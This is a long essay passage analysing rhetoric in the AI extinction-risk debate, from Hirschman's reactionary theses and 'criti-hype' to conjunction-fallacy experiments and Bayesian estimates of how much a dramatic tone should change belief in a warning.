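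The people who dismiss the warnings have at least as much money at stake as those who give them. Andreessen and David Sacks invest in technology companies. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and opened it by describing critics' accusation that their work endangers the world. If a grant is a reason to doubt a warning, an investment is also a reason to doubt a reassurance, though neither is evidence that the opposite claim is true.

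### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

The economist Albert Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, examined an argument that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution: that the reform will backfire. In his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he called this the perversity thesis and added two others, futility and jeopardy. Naughton, in *Reactionary rhetoric*, reproduces his definitions, which fit current arguments against slowing AI down:

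- Perversity: the measure makes the problem worse. If careful developers pause, careless ones overtake them, and the first superintelligence is more dangerous than it would have been.
- Futility: the measure fails to "make a dent". If one country stops, others continue, and the same AI arrives anyway.
- Jeopardy: the measure costs too much because it endangers something valuable that people already have, such as a country's lead in technology.

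A critic can't consistently make all three arguments about one proposal, since a pause that changes nothing, for example, can't also make matters worse. Any one of the three may still be true, as Hirschman knew. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books summed up Hirschman's verdict on the stock objections as "hyperbolic, and often wrong", which allows that they may sometimes be right. When Hirschman revisited the book in The American Prospect, he told reformers to look for the real dangers in their proposals, because opponents are good at spotting them.

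In the same article, Hirschman described a plan to take child support directly from the wages of absent fathers. Someone circulated a memorandum listing everything that could go wrong: fathers might press for abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman replied that merely imagining such reactions "says, of course, very little about their likely incidence". Sceptics make this complaint about scenarios in which AI kills everyone, but it also applies to their own scenarios about the effects of regulation.

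Hirschman had not planned to criticise reformers, but while writing the book he noticed that their arguments mirrored all three theses. Reformers claim that disaster will follow unless society acts at once, that history is on their side, or that all good reforms support one another and none has a drawback. He thought the claim of impending disaster was the easiest to give up, called it a form of blackmail, and advised reformers to argue instead that their policies are right and just.

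A reviewer in Chronicles, a conservative magazine, objected that disaster is sometimes impending. He gave the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan. Hirschman's advice also fits the AI debate poorly. A government can defend help for poor children as just, whether or not there is a threat of revolution. But the main argument for banning superintelligence is that it may kill people, and an advocate who stopped mentioning that would have few other arguments.

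In *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, Richard Shorten argues that the three theses describe conservatism in general, not reaction in particular. Their use in the AI debate is broader still, because the people who use them there are defending one of the fastest technological changes in history. It seems that anyone who opposes an intervention can use the theses, whatever their view of the past.

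### Cults and hysteria

Attacks on the people who give the warning are common, but they do not fit well into Hirschman's scheme. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that AI doomism was becoming "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion". In June 2023, Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that concern about AI risk had "developed into a cult". By Weiss-Blatt's criteria, an "AI doomer" invents scenarios without evidence, has read too much science fiction, and believes that he and a chosen few can stop the apocalypse if frightened people send money.

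Some of these criteria concern the argument, such as whether a scenario has evidence behind it, which a reader can check. Others concern the person making the argument, but whether that person reads science fiction has no bearing on whether a machine is dangerous. Anyone who calls a fear hysterical needs an estimate of the danger. The psychologist and writer Michael Shermer offered one when he told Yudkowsky that people are far more likely to die from lightning or bee stings than from AI, but past frequencies are weak evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

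Weiss-Blatt's language is at least as strong as that of the people she criticises. She describes the debate as "out-of-control panic" and sums up Yudkowsky's position as "data centers should be bombed". That summary omits that he was writing about states enforcing an agreement. It meets the definition of overdramatisation used for warnings, because it makes an already extreme proposal sound more extreme than the evidence supports.

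### The cost of delay

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Andreessen made the jeopardy thesis sound as dramatic as any warning about AI. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that allowing deaths that AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". The claim is reasonable when stated plainly. If AI will cure diseases, some people will die if those cures are delayed by a year.

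Calling the deaths caused by delaying AI "murder", as Andreessen does, doesn't help settle whether a delay would save lives overall. That depends on numbers he didn't give. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 6 million more. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. A reader who thinks the risk is negligible, as Andreessen does, will say that a delay can't achieve even that. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% will think it easily could, provided that people used the year to make AI safer.

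The June essay also warns that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". This is Hirschman's impending disaster, used here to argue against regulation. It has the same weaknesses as the warnings Andreessen rejects, since it gives no probability or date and rests on a scenario without precedent. It may still be right. Amodei, who disagrees with Andreessen about most of the risks, also wants democracies to stay ahead of China, and proposes withholding advanced chips from China so that democracies can proceed more carefully.

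In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech in which he said that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes the rules to its own advantage, for example by supporting requirements that only large firms can afford. Sacks added that Anthropic was mainly to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

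Experiments and incidents support Clark's word "creature" if it means that the systems' makers can't fully predict them, but not if listeners take it to mean that the systems are alive. Sacks's charge combines a claim about motive, which is hard to check, with a claim about effects, which is easier to check. Amodei points out that two state laws Anthropic supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million. This exemption makes the laws poor examples of regulation meant to hurt start-ups, so Sacks needs other examples, although Anthropic could still have had other commercial motives for supporting the laws.

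### Edison against alternating current

Industrialists have used fear for commercial ends. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison's company sold electric light that ran on low-voltage direct current, while George Westinghouse sold a rival system that used alternating current, which could carry power much further. Edison had predicted in a private letter of 1886 that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months. In 1888 the engineer Harold Brown, with help from Edison's laboratory, killed dogs with alternating current in front of an audience. Brown also helped arrange for New York to use Westinghouse generators in its first electric chair, which would associate Westinghouse's product with death.

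Edison published his own case in the *North American Review* in November 1889. High-voltage wires had killed people in New York, including a lineman who died above a crowded street a month earlier, and Edison wanted the authorities to prohibit alternating current altogether. When others proposed burying the wires, he used the futility thesis to support his warning, arguing that this would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and shops. He was wrong that engineers couldn't make the system acceptably safe. Insulation and better rules reduced the danger, and alternating current became the standard.

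Listeners in 1889 could see Edison's commercial interest and had good reason to discount his call for a ban, but the wires could still kill people. The parallel with AI is weaker than it looks, because Edison was warning about a competitor's product, while Amodei and Altman say that the advanced AI their own companies are trying to build may be catastrophic.

### Do extinction warnings sell AI?

In a 2021 post, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that helps the thing it attacks. Vice later took up the post, as did Belshaw in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel's target was critics who accept a company's inflated claims and add only that the results will be terrible. In a standard example, critics who say that Facebook's advertisements can control minds endorse what Facebook would like advertisers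 to believe.

Journalists were applying the idea to AI by 2023. Brian Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times, in a passage that Weiss-Blatt quotes, that a company needn't worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "fearsome power". The argument has since grown with the sums involved. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, sets it out after the September warnings, and it comes down to four steps:

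1. AI is extremely expensive to develop and its profits are still speculative, so the companies depend on investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings worth about a trillion dollars.
2. Investors will pay such prices only for a technology that they believe is extraordinarily powerful.
3. A technology that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful.
4. Extinction warnings therefore help to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it.

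Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, writes that the warnings can be "both alarmist and advertising", but he does not conclude that they are false. The technology critic Paris Marx went further in September 2026, comparing the extinction scenario to the plot of a science fiction film and questioning whether the industry can be trusted to describe its own future.

The first step is sound, but the second and third use "powerful" in different senses. An advertiser who believes Facebook can control minds wants to buy that service. Customers for AI want its general ability, and to them an AI that escapes from its owner is defective. A warning that AI will be both brilliant and uncontrollable may therefore raise an investor's estimate of the revenue and of the chance that something destroys that revenue.

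Serazio's own research counts against the fourth step. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they emphasized efficiency and empowerment. The messages these companies pay for are about book clubs and fan letters. He could answer that the commercials are aimed at consumers and the warnings of doom at investors, but he would then need evidence that investors respond to such warnings, for instance that investment speeds up after a prominent one. He also notes that AI is deeply unpopular with the public, and frightening people is unlikely to make it more popular.

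The usual reply to the marketing argument is that extinction warnings invite regulation and threaten the listings they supposedly promote. The proposals in Congress after Coxon's post included a ban on superintelligence, which would prohibit what investors are paying for. A cynical company would do better to describe its product as powerful and safe. This reply is more convincing for a ban than for mild regulation, which, as Sacks suspected, a large company might welcome if its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

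Each side of this argument explains part of what happens. The marketing account helps to explain why companies tolerate alarming statements by their staff, and why such statements get so much coverage. It doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell have given the same warning, as Yudkowsky did long before there were commercial chatbots. The appeal to regulation explains how a warning can go against the speaker's interests and therefore be sincere, but not why the people who give it keep building. Amodei's explanation in January was that others would continue regardless, and that he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop. Whether or not that reason is a good one, a person who was really frightened could hold it.

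None of this is much evidence about the danger itself, because companies would have a motive to advertise AI's power whether or not it was going to kill everyone.

### Worried critics of doom

Some of the sharpest complaints about melodrama come from people who want more work on AI safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who announced that human-level AI was imminent gave AI companies "essentially free publicity". He wrote this in early 2026, after Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, quarrelled with Anthropic over its refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones. In Marcus's account, exaggerated claims made the companies rich, then made governments want their systems, and may lead armies to rely on unreliable software. He also fears that nobody will listen when the real danger comes, and that the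 melodrama distracts from present harms such as cybercrime.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, says that even ten or twenty years is not a long time to prepare. He objects to how near and how confident the predictions are, and he lists things that the models of 2025 did badly, including planning and sticking to the rules of chess. Such a list dates quickly, but it is the right type of evidence. His causal argument is weaker, because he gives no way to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the companies' own publicity, or of products that people chose to use. His suggestion that the hype may lead to "thousands or millions of unnecessary deaths" is also a chain of unquantified possibilities ending in a catastrophe, which is what he objects to in others.

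In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's first rule for discussing AI risks is to avoid "doomerism", which he defines as both the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In his account, a backlash followed, the subject became polarised, and by 2025 politicians cared more about the opportunities of AI than its risks. In a footnote, he applies the same rule to optimists, whose prophecies of salvation he considers equally unhelpful.

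Amodei doesn't always follow his own advice. His essay offers a "battle plan", calls the arrival of powerful AI "inevitable", describes a clock ticking down and ends with the words "We have no time to lose." He says that nothing in it should communicate "certainty or even likelihood", but he also sees a very strong chance of powerful AI within a few years and thinks humanity's odds are good. He also uses two of Hirschman's theses when he warns that regulations often backfire and that a call to stop would fail. A writer at Quartz described the essay as a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

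Amodei named nobody, but the people he was criticising recognised themselves. Zvi called "doomerism" a slur and blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, who he said were far more sensational than the people they attacked. His example was Andreessen, who had called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". He admitted that his own side had made mistakes, including the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but thought most of that side had been remarkably restrained. He also argued that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying". Amodei's heading for the danger of an AI takeover is "Autonomy risks", and a busy reader could miss that this includes everyone dying.

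Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, complained in remarks that Zvi quotes that Amodei was unfair to leave his opponents unnamed. Amodei could then describe them as cranks while denying that he meant anyone in particular, and readers could not check his summary against what those people had said. Stewart also accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof by demanding definite evidence that a project will destroy the world before anyone changes course.

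Stewart has the stronger argument about whether the description is fair, because readers can test a charge that certain people lacked evidence only if they know who those people are and what they claimed. Neither side offers more than an impression of what caused the backlash, and both causes may have contributed. Amodei himself gives some support to the economic explanation near the end of the essay, where he says that even the simplest safety measures struggle to get through because AI will bring in trillions of dollars a year.

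## The argument that dramatic framing is a sign of bias

Dario Amodei's complaint about sensational voices in the AI debate is partly about manners. Some people in the rationalist community draw a stronger conclusion, that a dramatic tone is itself evidence against what the speaker is claiming. Their argument has four steps:

1. Vivid, story-like scenarios feel more likely than they are.
2. Dramatic claims spread easily and bind groups together, so the claims that reach an audience have been selected for drama as well as for truth.
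3. A dramatic claim is therefore more often overstated than a plain one.
4. So a listener should believe a warning less if it is dramatic.

Experiments support the claim about stories fairly well, but the evidence for the claim about selection is mostly anecdotal. How much a listener should conclude from either claim depends on numbers that nobody seems to have measured.

### Why detail makes a forecast feel likelier

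A flood caused by an earthquake can't be more probable than a flood, because every flood caused by an earthquake is a flood. Mathematicians call this the conjunction rule. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

where P stands for probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break the rule when the added detail makes a better story.

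Their best-known test describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the longer description, although it can't be more probable. Linda sounds like a feminist, so mentioning feminism makes the description fit her better but also makes it less likely to be true.

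The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To check this, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 other students rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the longer one as more likely. The error was less common among people asked which statement they would bet on to win $10 (56%) and among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36%). The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors shrink when the question is about counts of people. Collins describes his long dispute with Tversky and Kahneman in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

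A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine on technology and society, made a simpler objection after hearing Eliezer Yudkowsky lecture on the subject. The reporter called the example ridiculous, because "plausible does not mean probable" and people are merely more willing to believe a fuller account. This may well be how people think, but it is still an error, and it matters here because listeners make the same error when they treat a plausible story about a catastrophe as a probable one.

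Two further experiments tested forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about disasters in the following year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half judged the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood, and averaged 3.1%. That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that Russia would invade Poland *and* relations would break off. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although the outcome was less probable.

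Tversky and Kahneman thought that a forecaster who reads about Russia invading Poland naturally asks how likely a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations would be if the invasion happened. That probability is much higher than the probability of both events happening, so it raises the forecaster's estimate of the latter.

A more charitable reading is that the people who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a break that the others hadn't considered, since each forecaster saw only one version. In that case, the first group's 0.14% was too low, and the scenario corrected an oversight. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate a probability.

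A more important limit for the argument about drama is that the two versions differed in detail, not in emotion, and the sentence about Poland is unemotional. So the experiments are a good reason to distrust the sense that a detailed story, such as the one about the fictional AI Sable, is likely. They have little bearing on a bare claim like "it could kill us all", which has almost no details that could turn out wrong.

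Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, argued that bare claims of extinction tend to feel less likely than they are. Extinction could come about in several ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If there were seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes would be 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. People also tend to overestimate the chance that every step of a plan will succeed. A plan with seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, will work only about 48% of the time.

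He also described an experiment on how much business students would pay for terrorism insurance before a trip to Thailand. Students offered cover for the flight home would pay $17.19 on average, while those offered cover for the entire trip, including that flight, would pay only $7.44. People can spend money on a danger according to how vividly they imagine it rather than how great the risk is. A government frightened by one specific AI scenario may similarly pay for a defence against it and neglect defences that would work against many scenarios.

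Detail can also make reassurances sound more reliable than they are. Someone might say that we needn't worry about a technology because it has five separate safeguards. If all five must hold and each is 90% reliable, the chance of failure is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Yudkowsky wrote that he had made such mistakes himself. He had once given a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and he wrote that this now seemed to him "like complete gibberish".

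### Films and novels as evidence

When Yudkowsky tried to explain the risks of advanced AI in the 2000s, people often replied by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argued that this was a mistake, even though nobody in the conversation believed the films were true.

A novelist has to choose one outcome where a forecaster could spread belief over many. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20% probability. Characters can be ignorant, but the author still has to decide what happens, even where the future is uncertain. The finished story contains hundreds of guesses, and its title makes them seem like a single idea to accept or reject.

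He measured the evidence those guesses require in bits. One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim. If a scenario is as specific as one possibility among 2^100, it takes about 98 doublings to raise its chance to one in four, and only a few more to make it nearly certain. Someone who begins by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped the first 98 bits, which are nearly all the evidence the scenario needs.

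According to Yudkowsky, viewers of the Terminator films argue as if the films' nuclear war had happened on some other planet and were a precedent for ours. They did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the films. He writes that the film is "not believed, but it is available", meaning it comes to mind easily when people judge what is likely.

Films can also mislead by reassuring viewers. They need a struggle that people can win, so they show robot armies and human heroes, and a viewer may conclude that a real AI would give us time to fight back. Yudkowsky's essay is therefore an argument against using any story as evidence, whether or not it ends happily. This also applies to the story of Sable in the book he later wrote with Soares. Readers can use it to understand his argument, but should not count it as something that has happened.

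### Which arguments people find and spread

An audience could hear mainly overstated warnings even if nobody's judgement were distorted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hundred experts study a danger for which the evidence supports an estimate of 5%. They make honest errors in both directions, so their estimates range from 1% to 20%. A television producer who wants the most worried expert will book the one who says 20%, and viewers will hear an estimate four times too high from someone who isn't exaggerating. A producer who wants a debunker will book the one who says 1%, which is five times too low.

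The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a related argument in 2023 to explain his unease about estimates as high as an 80% chance of AI catastrophe by 2070. He was concerned more with the selection of arguments than with their tone. He argued that a small group of clever people had spent years finding and spreading arguments that AI would be catastrophic, while no group had put comparable effort into finding arguments that it wouldn't be. Someone who read everything available would therefore find the case for danger more convincing, even if an equal search would have turned up equally good arguments on both sides.

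Sempere's point is sound, but readers can't use it to work out how much to adjust, because nobody knows what the missing search for counterarguments would have found. The people who worried about AI may have found more arguments because there were more to find. The imbalance has probably also shrunk since then, because investors and companies with a lot of money at stake now have good reason to look for counterarguments and publicise the ones they like.

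The argument also holds that dramatic claims are more likely to spread. This fits the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described, in which each repetition makes a danger easier to recall. It also fits the case of Jacob Coxon, whose warning that "it could kill us all" reached an enormous audience, while his remark on CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction did not become a slogan. But "hoax" and "cult" also spread easily, and they bind people together just as effectively. If spreading easily is a reason for suspicion, it applies to the most popular dismissals as much as to the most popular warnings.

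### Prophecies of the end

People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, uses this record to argue against warnings about AI. It mainly criticises the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 0.1% for climate change.

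The essay relies on work by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, who noticed that early Jewish and Christian writers who felt alienated from the world looked forward to a new one in which God would give people glorified bodies. Some popular writers on robotics promise something similar, with evolution in place of God and uploaded minds in place of resurrected bodies. The student is 95% confident that predictions of apocalyptic AI parallel religious narratives and that this should reduce their credibility somewhat, but admits not knowing how much.

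Many of the similarities that Geraci lists concern paradise, and most people who warn of extinction aren't promising one. The other similarities are hard to avoid, because any warning that everyone may die soon unless people act will sound like a prophecy. These features are about as common in true warnings as in false ones, so they are little help in telling the two apart. Features that the subject doesn't require would be more informative, for example if believers had kept moving a predicted date after it passed or thought that only members of their own group would be saved.

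The record of failed prophecies is also less damning than it looks because, as the essay admits, nobody would be left to record one that came true.

The essay describes climate scientists' claims as apocalyptic too, but exempts the scientists from its suspicion because their predictions have been tested. It cites a review in which all 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 correctly projected warming, and 10 matched the observed rate. AI researchers, by contrast, had repeatedly promised more than they delivered. A 1973 British report recorded widespread disappointment in the field, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million ended quietly in 1992.

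This comparison of two track records is reasonable, though the disappointments it lists end in the early 1990s and were failures to build capable machines, not false warnings about them. But the essay excuses one set of apocalyptic claims because of the evidence behind them, so the apocalyptic tone adds little to the argument, and a reader could have compared the evidence without mentioning religion.

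### Doom as a habit

Some of the doubts come from inside the rationalist community. In 2022 a LessWrong member who writes as Valentine described the site's talk of AI doom as a kind of addictive game. In his account, people think about the end of the world to distract themselves from older emotional pain. Their bodies respond as if to an attacker, with a racing heart and quick breathing, which makes everything feel urgent and important. The relief never lasts because the pain is still there, so they go back to thinking about AI. Valentine had been through this himself and had come close to suicide during his worst period. He advised readers to notice the physical fear and let it settle before deciding anything.

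Valentine claimed that people aren't seeing their situation accurately if their bodies are in a state of emergency over a problem they can't affect in the next few minutes. He said explicitly that he was not denying the risk from AI.

The replies were divided. Several readers recognised themselves and were grateful, and one described friends who competed over how worried they were, to seem clever. This is roughly what we would expect if the argument about drama is right, since alarm that earns status will tend to grow whether or not the evidence does. Another reader thought people on the site were becoming convinced of ever shorter timelines without enough evidence.

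Other readers said their inner experience was nothing like this and they still expected AI to wipe out humanity. Some complained that Valentine's method would work against any belief people care about, because he treated the wish to argue back as a symptom of the addiction. One offered the counterexample of someone locked in a room without water, with a five-digit combination lock on the door. Trying all 100,000 codes at one per second takes almost 28 hours, so this person needs to hurry even though no single minute decides whether they live. Defenders of the post answered that a pounding heart wouldn't help the person open the lock.

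These anecdotes come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common the habit is, but they make it credible that fear and status keep some people talking about doom. Those motives would explain why people kept believing in the danger if it weren't real. They don't show that it isn't real, just as a person's anxiety disorder doesn't show that their house has no gas leak. One commenter suggested giving the same research problem to a frightened group and a calm one to see which makes more progress. That test can be run without settling whether the danger is real.

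### Fools who say the sun is shining

Stories make a catastrophe feel more likely than it is, but another mental shortcut makes it feel less likely. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky described the habit of judging a claim improbable because it doesn't resemble what usually happens. He called this the mirror image of the error about Linda. His examples of things that seem absurd to people include eggs that unscramble themselves and machines that think.

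Dismissing claims that sound absurd works most of the time, since nearly all absurd claims are false. It fails when the world changes or when the truth is unfamiliar. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a man who hears about evolution, is sure that monkeys can't turn into humans, and sees no need to think further. Physicists can make the same mistake. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard proposed that a nuclear chain reaction could be used in weapons.

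Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone is therefore prone to two opposite errors, and it isn't obvious which is larger. If they already found the claim ridiculous and then discount it again for being dramatic, they may be counting the same reaction twice.

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Yudkowsky's warning against this is that reversed stupidity is not intelligence. He borrowed an example from the novelist Robert Pirsig, who wrote that it doesn't get dark just because a fool says the sun is shining. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky asked readers who suspect an opponent of bias to refute the opponent's factual errors first and, if there are none, to ask why the psychology matters. He gave the example of a novel about an asteroid strike. Critics may reasonably call it lurid and apocalyptic, but the chance of a strike can only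 be estimated from astronomy and the historical record.

The objection is right that the origin of a belief can't show that it is false, but it is too strong as a claim about evidence, because people who can't check the astronomy have to decide how far to trust the astronomer. If somebody would have announced a catastrophe whatever the facts were, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a listener should ignore it and return to the odds they held before. Going below those odds would make sense only if the person were *less* likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real than when it isn't.

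### How far drama should move the odds

Suppose that a listener thinks one warning in ten is accurate and the rest are overstated, so the prior odds of accuracy are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of accurate warnings are dramatic, and 80% of overstated ones. All of these figures are illustrative. The likelihood ratio of drama is then 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, and Bayes' rule gives

1/9 × 0.75 = 1/12

Odds of 1 to 12 are a probability of 1 in 13, so the listener's confidence that the warning is accurate falls from 10% to 7.7%. This small drop would rarely change what anyone ought to do.

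If only 20% of accurate warners spoke dramatically and everything else stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 0.25, the odds would become 1 to 36, and the probability that a dramatic warning is accurate would drop to 2.7%. Dramatic and plain delivery would then both be useful signs. Out of 1,000 warnings, 80 of the 100 accurate ones and 180 of the 900 overstated ones would be plain, so a plainly worded warning would have a 31% chance of being accurate.

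Most of the disagreement about tone is over how common drama is in accurate warnings relative to overstated ones. Some evidence suggests that careful scientists hold back, which would favour a ratio below 1. But experiments suggest that people who deliver threatening messages can seem more competent, which gives both accurate and mistaken speakers a reason to be dramatic and would push the ratio back towards 1. If people who have seen a real danger are the most likely to shout, the ratio could exceed 1. For example, if 80% of accurate warnings and 60% of overstated ones were dramatic, a dramatic tone would raise belief that a warning is accurate from 10% to about 13%.

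An overstated warning can still be about a real danger. Someone who says there is a 50% chance of extinction when the evidence supports 5% has overstated the risk tenfold, but a 5% chance would still be one of the most serious dangers anyone has ever faced.

A dramatic warning can also be evidence of danger, even if it is weaker evidence than a calm one. In the earlier example, an inspector's warning had a likelihood ratio of 8 and raised the estimated chance that a dam would fail from 2% to 14%. Suppose that inspectors are dramatic in 60% of their warnings about dams that later fail and 80% of their warnings about dams that hold. The drama then has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so a dramatic warning has a combined ratio of 8 × 0.75 = 6 and raises the chance of failure to about 11%. Even with the harsher ratio of 0.25, the chance is about 4%, twice the base rate, so families would be wrong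 to conclude from the inspector's shouting that their dam is safer than average.

The same reasoning applies to dismissals of the risk. If people who overstate their reassurances are more likely than others to call the other side a cult, then a listener who hears the word "cult" should trust the reassurance a little less.

### Once the listener knows the argument

A courier's groan while lifting a parcel is some evidence that the parcel is heavy, but it adds nothing once the parcel has been weighed. In 2007, Yudkowsky applied this idea to debates, writing that argument "screens off" authority. If experts believe a claim because of the evidence for it, someone who knows all of that evidence learns nothing more from the experts' belief. Similarly, someone who has fully assessed a speaker's argument should learn nothing more from the speaker's tone, provided that tone is related to accuracy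 only through the quality of the argument.

Suppose, for example, that 200 of 2,000 warnings are accurate, and that strong arguments support 75% of the accurate warnings and 25% of the overstated ones. Suppose also that speakers with a strong argument are dramatic half the time, while speakers with a weak one are dramatic 90% of the time, perhaps because they have little else to offer. Then 60% of the accurate warnings and 80% of the overstated ones are dramatic, the same overall rates as before.

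| Warning | Accurate | Overstated | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument, dramatic | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| Strong argument, plain | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| Weak argument, dramatic | 45 | 1,215 | 3.6% |
| Weak argument, plain | 5 | 135 | 3.6% |

A listener who knows only that a warning is dramatic should give it a 7.7% chance of being accurate. If they examine the argument and find it strong, the chance is 25% whether the delivery was calm or dramatic, because the likelihood ratio of drama is then 1 rather than 0.75.

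Real readers make mistakes, which weakens the screening more than one might expect. If they can tell a strong argument from a weak one only 80% of the time, the ratio among arguments they judge strong rises only from 0.75 to 0.79. At 95% accuracy, it reaches 0.91. A layperson who has skimmed a summary of the case for AI risk therefore cannot yet justifiably say that tone is irrelevant, though a specialist who has spent years on it may be able to.

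Screening also fails when the listener has to accept some of the case on trust, as with the private conversations Coxon reported. A speaker may also leave out facts that weaken the case. If dramatic speakers do that more often, their tone is still informative to anyone who has heard only their version.

A near-certain claim needs more evidence than a modest estimate, even when it is stated calmly. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky told Horgan that anyone with a well-calibrated belief at 99% must have combined good enough priors with strong enough evidence. He called this a law rather than a demand.

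The way an argument is told may affect a reader's judgement of it, because a detailed story feels more likely than it should. One way to correct for this is to restate the claim as a plain probability before judging it. If the speaker gave no number, as Coxon didn't, the reader can ask for one and for the reasons behind it.

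## Understatement as the opposite error

A speaker who presents a danger as smaller, later or less certain than their evidence supports misleads an audience just as an alarmist does. In 2013 Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to make this error, which they called "erring on the side of least drama".

### A higher bar for alarming results

Scientists value restraint and try to keep emotion out of their work. A finding that the sea may rise by several metres provokes emotion, which feels unprofessional. Brysse and colleagues argued that scientists therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team is 90% sure of each of two findings, one alarming and one mild. If it requires 95% confidence for the alarming finding and 80% for the mild one, it will publish only the mild one. Readers then get too reassuring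 a picture, even though nobody has lied.

Fear of attack also leads scientists to understate risks. The climatologist James Hansen wrote that scientists feel the danger of "crying wolf" more immediately than that of "fiddling while Rome burns". But Brysse and colleagues thought the habit was older than the politics of climate change. They noted that many geologists in the 1980s resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry or political party had a stake in the answer. The palaeontologist Dale Russell said that his colleagues preferred explanations that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

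The meteorite claim was both surprising and dramatic, so the resistance to it could have been ordinary caution. By Bayes' rule, a claim with low prior odds needs stronger evidence, so scientists are right to be stricter with surprising claims. They are biased in the way Brysse and colleagues describe only if they require stronger evidence for an alarming claim than for an equally improbable harmless one.

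### Sea level since 1990

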